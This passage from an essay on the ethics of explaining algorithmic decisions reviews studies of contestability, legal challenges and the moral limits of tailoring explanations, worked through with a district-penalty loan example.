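None of these experiments measured how many more people would appeal after reading one explanation rather than another. The closest evidence comes from a study Yurrita and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan and asked which two would best help someone contest it. Counterfactuals combined with a list of each fact's influence received 29% of the choices, while counterfactuals alone received 17%. When asked what they would want to contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the facts the bank had used or the weights it gave them, and ten mentioned the use of AI itself. A letter with a single counterfactual about income would tell them almost nothing about the bank's facts and weights or its use of AI.

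Participants in a study of a public authority showed the same interest in how the system works. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a made-up letter from their city, which had supposedly used an AI system to find that they were renting illegally. The letter warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They later saw a sheet describing the system, including how much each fact had raised their risk score.

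The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the decision and to get support in making their case, including from other people in the same position. A better letter could meet only some of these needs. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but had not used as of January 2024.

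Yurrita (2023) argued in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people need to know why an organisation built and deployed a system, as well as why it reached a particular result. In the loan case, that would include who decided to put the district into the formula and why. Residents of district A could use this information to challenge the decision together. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts, who distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and courts from less formal channels.

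Sometimes people already know what went wrong. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook had suspended. He had a good idea why, because the company then had a policy on real names. He needed a way to get the decision reversed more than he needed an explanation.

### Spotting a wrong decision

People who feel better informed are not necessarily better at recognising mistakes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) studied people who made decisions using AI recommendations. Explanations that listed the important facts changed how fair people thought the system was, which was related to how often they followed it. But the explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

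More conversation doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people, recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each could question a researcher about either a system that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people before deciding whether to adopt it. The answers made participants more confident, but participants still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to leave the understanding to others. People who thought a system was risky mostly asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who thought it was safe asked how it worked. An applicant who trusts her lender might therefore never ask the question that would expose the penalty.

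The most recent experiment is more encouraging, but it gave explanations to the people making the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions on their own, with an AI system, and with an AI system plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. The paper concludes that the explanations made decisions fairer. If they have the same effect on people who review appeals, an explanation might help an applicant most when it goes to the person who hears her case.

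### Winning

The best evidence here on who wins comes from Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, in which people or authorities challenged decisions that involved an algorithm. The cases covered seven areas, including credit, employment and government benefits. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a court victory, an order against the organisation, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars. The success rates exclude ongoing cases.

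| Challengers' access to evidence about the system | Successful | Unsuccessful | Ongoing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six challenges that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what their users post. Evidence didn't help these challengers because the law gave them no claim.

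Evidence can affect whether people succeed in contesting a decision. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare a tutoring company's decisions across many applicants. The comparison showed that the company's software rejected older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not check the risk score that a Wisconsin court had considered in sentencing him. The state's supreme court saw the system's secrecy as a problem but allowed courts to use the system.

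The difference between 9% and 97% greatly overstates what access to evidence would do for an ordinary applicant. Stewart makes no causal claim and warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. The study's method adds to the problem, because many of the cases came from published enforcement actions that were included because they had ended in a formal finding, a consent decree or a substantial settlement. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case can usually do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Only 11 of the finished cases involved no access, and one researcher did all the coding.

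In the records, a precise explanation that people couldn't use, such as "your score was 42" with no threshold or list of factors, did about as well as no explanation. Stewart judged that lack of evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases (75%), and lack of any explanation in 7%. But people who never learn why an organisation refused them seldom go to court, so the 7% figure may be far too low.

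Stewart counted disputes but not the refusals that nobody challenged, so these figures are not rates of appeal. They may also omit appeals within companies and public agencies, although most refused applicants would try these first. Lenders' records of appeals could supply the missing data, but only if they include everyone who was refused.

Suppose a lender sends 1,000 refused applicants a letter citing their income, and 20 appeal and ten win. It sends another 1,000 a letter citing their district, and 200 appeal and 80 win. Eight times as many people in the second group get their refusals reversed, even though the share of appeals that succeed is lower, at 40% rather than 50%. To learn what explanations contribute, a regulator would have to measure the share of refusals that are reversed, and lenders would have to assign the letters at random.

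### What the applicant would need

The applicant's possible letters differ greatly in what they would let her contest.

| What the lender tells her | What she could contest |
|---|---|
| Her score of 40 and the threshold of 60 | Nothing specific |
| 20,000 euros more would have been enough | A wrong income in her file |
| Four more years in the job would have been enough | A wrong starting date in her file |
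| A different district would have been enough | The use of her address |
| District is the largest factor, compared with approved applicants | Probably the use of her address, though not yet its decisive effect |
| District contributes nothing, compared with her neighbours | Nothing about her address, and she may wrongly rule it out |
| The facts in her file | Any mistake in them |

A short letter can cover both a wrong record and the district penalty, which no single counterfactual does. It could say, "We recorded an income of 40,000 euros, four years in your job and an address in district A. You scored 40 and needed 60. We deducted 20 points for your address and would have approved you without that deduction." The applicant could check the three facts and would have a good reason to demand a review.

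The lender could answer that its records show more defaults in district A. To win the review, she might then need to know who lives there, how the lender treats similar people elsewhere, and whether a formula without the penalty would predict repayment equally well. A letter can't contain all of that, so she would need a regulator, lawyer or case worker who can demand it from the lender.

None of these studies gave people with opposed interests different explanations of the same decision. In Kim's story, everyone judged the bank as an outsider. The systems that write separate explanations for patients and clinicians come closer, but both audiences want the prediction to be right.

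An experiment could use the loan case. Some participants would play refused applicants and be paid if they got the refusal reversed. Others would play investors, paid according to the value of the loans, or regulators, paid for finding unlawful penalties. The researchers would randomly give each group either the same full record or a different true explanation, and let half the groups compare what they had received. They could then count how many applicants appealed, how many identified the district penalty and how many won, and separately ask the applicants how fairly they felt the lender had treated them.

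## When tailoring is morally permissible

An applicant may have a moral complaint about a letter that kept her from appealing, even if her appeal would have failed. The case against tailoring explanations when interests conflict runs as follows:

1. People subject to an important decision have a claim to the information they need to protect their interests.
2. The provider chooses which true facts each of them learns.
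3. The provider gains when some of them do not act.
4. Someone who owes a person information may not decide how much to hand over by asking what they would gain from that person's ignorance.
5. So a provider that chooses its explanations to suit itself wrongs the people who needed what it left out.

The second and third premises describe the lender accurately. The fourth applies only if the lender owes the applicant information. A shop that doesn't mention a rival's lower prices also gains from its customers' ignorance, but few people think it wrongs them, because it doesn't owe them that information. The first premise is therefore the one to examine.

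Even if all its premises are true, the argument allows some differences between explanations. A lender that tells the applicant everything she has a claim to takes nothing from her by telling the regulator more. The argument requires a minimum for each audience, beyond which the provider is free to choose what to include. It also gives a reason for someone other than the provider to set that minimum, since the applicant can't tell whether a self-interested lender has included everything she needs.

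### A claim to explanation

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) defends something close to the first premise. On its account, a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and cost no more than people could reasonably accept. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, which has three parts:

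- *representation*, or having a say in what the rules are
- *agency*, or planning one's life so as to meet the rules
- *accountability*, or getting mistakes and unfairness corrected

Josef K. can do none of these. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and eventually execute him without telling him the charge or the rules. Vredenburgh's real example is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain them.

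The interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, either because the institutions coerce them or distribute goods that matter for justice, such as credit. If many lenders used different formulas, the applicant would depend less on any one lender and would have a weaker claim to a detailed explanation from this one.

Different parts of self-advocacy require different explanations. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying loans. To hold an institution to account, they need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. For the loan applicant to hold the lender to account, its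 letter would have to say something like "We deduct 20 points for district A because borrowers there have defaulted more often." She could challenge that reason, whereas the income letter only helps her plan.

On this view, everyone subject to a rule has a claim to the same core explanation. Vredenburgh thinks a general duty to personalise explanations would burden decision-makers too much, and proposes free experts and advocates to help people use the common version. Most of the tailoring would therefore come from people who work for the decision subject. A general explanation can also be useful without tailoring. In Australia, a government algorithm looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without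 knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

### Cost and lay understanding

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases a right to an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what people want than some alternative. It also objects that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar areas of science and social policy. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

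The loan case partly supports this criticism, because an audit of refusals could expose the district penalty without an explanation to the applicant. Karlan and Kugelberg make an exception for cases where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these too rare to support a general right. How rare they are depends on how often somebody audits decisions. Some Finnish lenders had never checked whether their scoring complied with equality law, so an explanation may have been their applicants' only protection.

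Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that people can use explanations for self-advocacy only if those explanations are reliable and open to independent checking. This requirement conflicts with accuracy when nobody can set the criteria in advance, as when a company looks for an unusually inventive researcher. A general demand for full explanations would make such decisions worse, so Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation. Legality, fairness and trust can still require full explanations in particular cases. The lender's formula sets the criteria in advance, so the conflict with accuracy doesn't arise, and the applicant's complaint about the district concerns legality and fairness in any case.

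Other critics doubt that ordinary people could use an explanation. Huang and Grote describe an argument by Grote and Paulo that most people lack the statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. Ankolekar raises a similar worry about patients in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* and suggests asking whether they can use an explanation instead of whether they received one.

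Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and giving people free help. If a model is too complicated to describe both simply and accurately, the answer depends on what is at stake. An institution that distributes harms or entitlements should not use an opaque procedure if people have no chance to learn how to follow its rules. It has more room for abstract explanations when it distributes benefits.

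The lender cannot justify leaving the district out of the income letter by citing cost or complexity. It is already writing to the applicant, so mentioning the district would take only one more sentence, no harder to understand than the one about income. When a provider says it left something out for simplicity, a useful check is whether it also leaves out equally complicated facts that make it look good.

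### The publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (translation quoted in *Publicity (I)*, 2009, a post on a blog about Kant). A maxim is roughly the policy on which a person acts. The modern version of this test owes most to John Rawls. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) describes it as the requirement that moral rules be suitable to be widely known, taught and used to justify behaviour.

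For tailored explanations, the question is whether the provider could openly tell each audience what it told the others and why the explanations differed. Suppose one lender names all three factors in the applicant's letter and sends the regulator its full formula and default statistics. It would lose nothing by telling her, "We sent the regulator our formula and figures. We left them out of your letter to keep it short, but you can ask for them." A lender that had sent the income letter would have to write, "We told the regulator that your address counted against you. We did not tell you, because you might have contested the refusal." Disclosing this would defeat the lender's policy, which works only on applicants who don't know about it.

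Passing the test does not prove that a policy is right. Kant noted that people with enough power do not need to hide their maxims. For example, the only lender in a town might print the district penalty in its advertisements, because refused applicants would have nowhere else to go.

The result also depends on how the provider describes its policy. A lender that wants to avoid complaints could claim that it tells each audience what that audience can act on, which sounds harmless. We can find the real policy by asking what the lender would do if its interests changed. If it would have mentioned the address if doing so had made complaints less likely, then avoiding complaints is part of its policy, and the lender has to be able to say so openly.

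A purely hypothetical test is also easy to pass. Kant's test applies to the maxim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity. The action and the person's actual motives need not be disclosable, so the test may leave room for actual secrecy. The entry also quotes the philosopher David Luban, who thought officials are most likely to make policies that could survive publicity if the policies are likely to become public. *Making the Ideal Real* attributes to Kant a stronger duty, which forbids keeping one's maxims secret at all. A lender that applies the test privately will probably conclude that it passes, so it should publish its policy on what it tells each audience.

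### Secret moral reasons

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought an action could be right even if it failed a test of this kind. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, which can change when an action is made public. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics*, reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He knew that most people reject this idea and thought it useful that they do, so he concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

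The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's view and argue that it follows from consequentialism, the broader theory that an action's rightness depends on its consequences. According to Hooker, they also accept that consequentialists usually have strong reasons to support transparency. In Singer's own example, if asking people to make large sacrifices for charity would lead them to give less, it is better to ask publicly for smaller ones, even if people ought to give more. Voiron and Puumala (2025) have since applied Sidgwick's idea to individual action on climate change.

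A lender could use the same reasoning. Suppose that people in district A do default more often, and that many would give false addresses if they knew about the penalty. Disclosing it would then increase losses, and all borrowers would pay more. The lender might do the most good overall by not disclosing the penalty or its decision to withhold it.

Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, reviews the common objections to secret morality and finds that consequentialists can answer most of them.

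| Objection | Consequentialist answer |
|---|---|
| A morality has to be something its followers can propose to everyone. | This settles a moral question by definition. |
| Secrecy involves deception, manipulation and elitism. | These are usually wrong, but not when they lead to better results. |
| It is unfair to judge people by rules they do not know. | Nobody has to blame people for breaking such rules. |
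| A secret theory cannot guide people. | It can guide them through simpler rules. |
| Keeping evidence from people is wrong in itself. | Moral duties can outweigh duties about evidence. |

Cholbi's own objection concerns what we can know about other people's burdens. Every moral theory implies that some people should bear burdens, and those people usually know best how heavy the burdens are. Their testimony can be wrong, as when Dickens's Scrooge finds ordinary moral demands excessive, but nobody can justify the burdens without considering it. Insiders therefore can't justify a theory's burdens among themselves while hiding the theory from the people who bear them. Because this objection is about missing evidence, consequentialists can't dismiss it by rejecting its moral assumptions.

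A lender could collect part of the evidence without revealing anything, by asking people in district A how being refused a loan harms them. But it couldn't find out this way how they feel about losing points for where they live, because they don't know about the penalty. Cholbi's objection therefore applies well to the district penalty.

Sidgwick's argument would not help this lender much even if the objection failed. It justifies secrecy only for someone who weighs everyone's happiness impartially, but the lender has a financial interest in its estimate of how many people would lie. The argument also requires that the secret last, and the applicant may hear about the penalty from an ombudsman.

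### Withholding a fact openly

A provider can withhold a fact without hiding that it does so. For example, a lender could write, "Our fraud check stopped your application. We do not publish the signs it looks for, because people could use them to cheat. An independent reviewer has the list and can examine your case." Sidgwick would sometimes go further and keep secret both an exception to the usual rules and the policy of keeping such exceptions secret.

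The applicant doesn't learn the signs, but she knows that they exist, why the lender is withholding them and who can check them. She can also object to the policy itself. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017) takes a similar view of democratic politics, in which duties of transparency coexist with permission to act in private.

Such a notice is useful only if it identifies the kind of fact the provider is withholding. The lender can't write a useful notice about the district penalty, because "We have left out a fact about your address" would reveal the penalty, and a vaguer notice would give the applicant nothing to ask about. The lender therefore needs a good reason to withhold the penalty, and can't replace that reason by publishing a policy.

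Open withholding also requires some way to challenge the decision. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a paper by Seth Lazar, who argues that people must widely be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. For cases where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes including stable published principles, short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have the decision reviewed.

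Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which an institution is legitimate if people believe it exercises its power rightfully. People may believe this because a letter misled them. Their acceptance is better evidence that a policy is fair if they know what the provider is withholding.

### Different reasons for one rule

Political philosophers have a related dispute about whether people may accept the same law for different reasons. Rawls thought citizens should settle the most basic political questions by reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Convergence theorists, such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, require only that each citizen have a good enough reason of their own. A religious citizen might support a law requiring a weekly day of rest because scripture commands it, and a trade unionist because workers need it. On the convergence view, the law can be justified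 to both.

It is less clear whether speakers may offer reasons they themselves reject, as an atheist minister would by citing scripture to defend the day of rest. Jonathan Quong and Micah Schwartzman have both defended sincerity requirements. Quong worries that a speaker who thinks a reason is bad can't sincerely claim that it justifies the law to someone else. Schwartzman values sincerity partly because public debate works better when people can trust the reasons others give. A convergence theorist can answer that the minister may sincerely believe that religious citizens have this reason, given their other beliefs.

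This dispute is about reasons that support a rule. An explanation of a decision also states why somebody made it, and that statement has to be true. Vredenburgh likewise separates explanation from public justification, which requires reasons that all citizens should find reasonable.

Suppose the lender checks every applicant's income to limit its own losses. It may tell an investor that the checks protect returns, and tell the applicant that they protect her from a debt she can't repay. Both are good reasons for the rule. But if the lender tells her, "We check your income to protect you," it is claiming a motive it doesn't have, and the claim is false even though she would accept that motive. The lender could honestly write, "We check incomes to limit our losses. The checks also protect you from taking on too much debt."

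A provider can adapt its arguments for a rule to each audience more freely than its explanation of a decision. Explanations of one decision can differ, because the decision has many causes, but each must cite real causes. Even a sincere argument for a rule can mislead someone who mistakes it for an explanation of why the provider acted.

### Showing that a decision is correct

Some philosophers argued in 2026 that showing that a decision is correct matters more than showing how an algorithm reached it. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnicity. Learning that his ethnicity played a part would not tell him or his doctor whether the advice was good. They would benefit more from hearing that chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of food, which the doctor had overlooked and which is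 central to his life and culture.

One proposal is to have a second model generate an argument for the first model's recommendation, whether or not the argument matches how the first model produced it. A person then reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation. Supporters claim this would serve fairness, trust, and people's ability to plan and to challenge decisions at least as well as revealing how the algorithm works.

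They test the idea on a bank whose algorithm refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The bank's stated reason is that his score is below 720, but similar white applicants are usually refused only if they score below 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The philosophers agree that the bank is treating him unfairly, but they argue that regular audits of its stated reasons would expose this without anyone examining the algorithm.

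Such audits may be less effective than the proposal assumes. In a simulation by Zhou and Joachims, conflicts between a provider's justifications did little to expose a racist system. But an auditor would find exact thresholds like the bank's easier to compare.

The proposal also depends on a person who actually considers the argument. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects evidence that people often rely on AI advice too much or too little. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without advice, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, with 181 professional recruiters, those given a more accurate AI system put in less effort and made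 worse decisions than those given a less accurate one. Neither experiment tested a second model that argues for the recommendation, but both suggest that a person who is nominally making the decision may not weigh the advice properly.

Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid uses in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and people only check its outputs. They could still use opaque systems in other roles, as long as people can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

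The philosophers are right that knowing how a decision came about doesn't settle whether it was right. The applicant may know that the lender deducted 20 points for her district and still not know whether it had a good reason to. But a good argument for refusing her wouldn't be enough either. The lender could say that an income of 40,000 euros and four years in a job are weak security for a loan. That may be true, but the lender approves people outside district A with the same figures, so it doesn't treat the argument as sufficient in their cases. She needs to know the real rule to discover this. If the lender offers such an argument anyway, it should add that this was not how it reached the decision.

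### Four cases

A lender that hides the district fails on every count. The applicant needs the fact to hold the lender to account, and the lender could not openly give its reason for leaving it out. If it says it refused her because of her income, its account is true but incomplete in a way she can't detect. Telling the regulator about the district might stop the practice for future applicants, but this applicant would still not know that she had grounds to challenge her refusal. If the lender is reasonably worried about false addresses, it can ask for proof of address. It may leave the default statistics out of her letter if it tells her how to get them.

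A lender has a better reason to hide its fraud detector's signals. Suppose the detector checks whether the same bank statement appears in several applications. If the lender published this, dishonest applicants would alter the statements. Honest applicants don't need to know about the check, because they only have to tell the truth to follow the rule. The lender can tell everyone why it hides the signals.

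But honest people also need protection from mistakes. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the detector stops 40 of the fraudulent ones and 200 honest ones. Five out of six people it stops are then honest. The lender should tell everyone it stops that a fraud check stopped their application, let them prove who they are and have a person review the case. An independent auditor should also inspect the signals, because a secret list could include living in district A. With these safeguards, the lender may withhold the signals from applicants, and the legal grounds for secrecy also support this.

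Suppose a hospital uses a points system to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. It faces a different kind of conflict, because the patients' interests clash more with each other's than with the hospital's.

| Points for | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 42 | 30 |
| Expected benefit | 20 | 18 |
| Waiting time | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 62 |

The first patient gets the kidney and mainly needs to know about the operation. The second needs to know why the hospital passed her over and what will happen next. The hospital can tell her that the other patient's more urgent need outweighed her longer wait, but it should not reveal that patient's identity or medical history. It can be open with both patients about how their explanations differ, since the same confidentiality rule benefits each of them.

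Now suppose the second patient received 18 points for expected benefit because her record lists her as a smoker. As a non-smoker, she would have received 25, which would have raised her total to 69 and got her the kidney. A doctor might leave this out to spare her feelings. The hospital gains nothing by her ignorance, so the argument about conflicts of interest doesn't apply. But she still needs to know, because if she gave up smoking years ago, the record is wrong and correcting it could affect the next allocation. The doctor could instead tell her that the details might include something she could correct, then ask how much she wants to know. If she declines to hear them, the hospital is respecting her choice by leaving them out.

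In the last case, the lender pays a lawyer to defend the refusal before a tribunal. The lawyer chooses the facts that help the lender, and may argue for the district penalty without believing it is fair. This is acceptable because everybody knows what the lawyer's job is. The lawyer could announce, "I am presenting the best case for my client," without changing how anyone hears the argument. The tribunal also hears somebody else argue for the applicant.

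The lawyer may not invent a motive for the lender, since that would misreport why the lender acted. The arrangement is also fair only if the applicant's side can get the formula.

The income letter has none of these safeguards. The applicant reads it as an account of what happened, with no opponent to answer it and no tribunal to compare the two sides. The same would be true of a chatbot that the lender presents as neutral but has instructed to defend its refusals. If the lender wants an advocate, it should say that the chatbot speaks for the lender, give the applicant a separate and complete account of the decision, and tell her where to find her own advocate.
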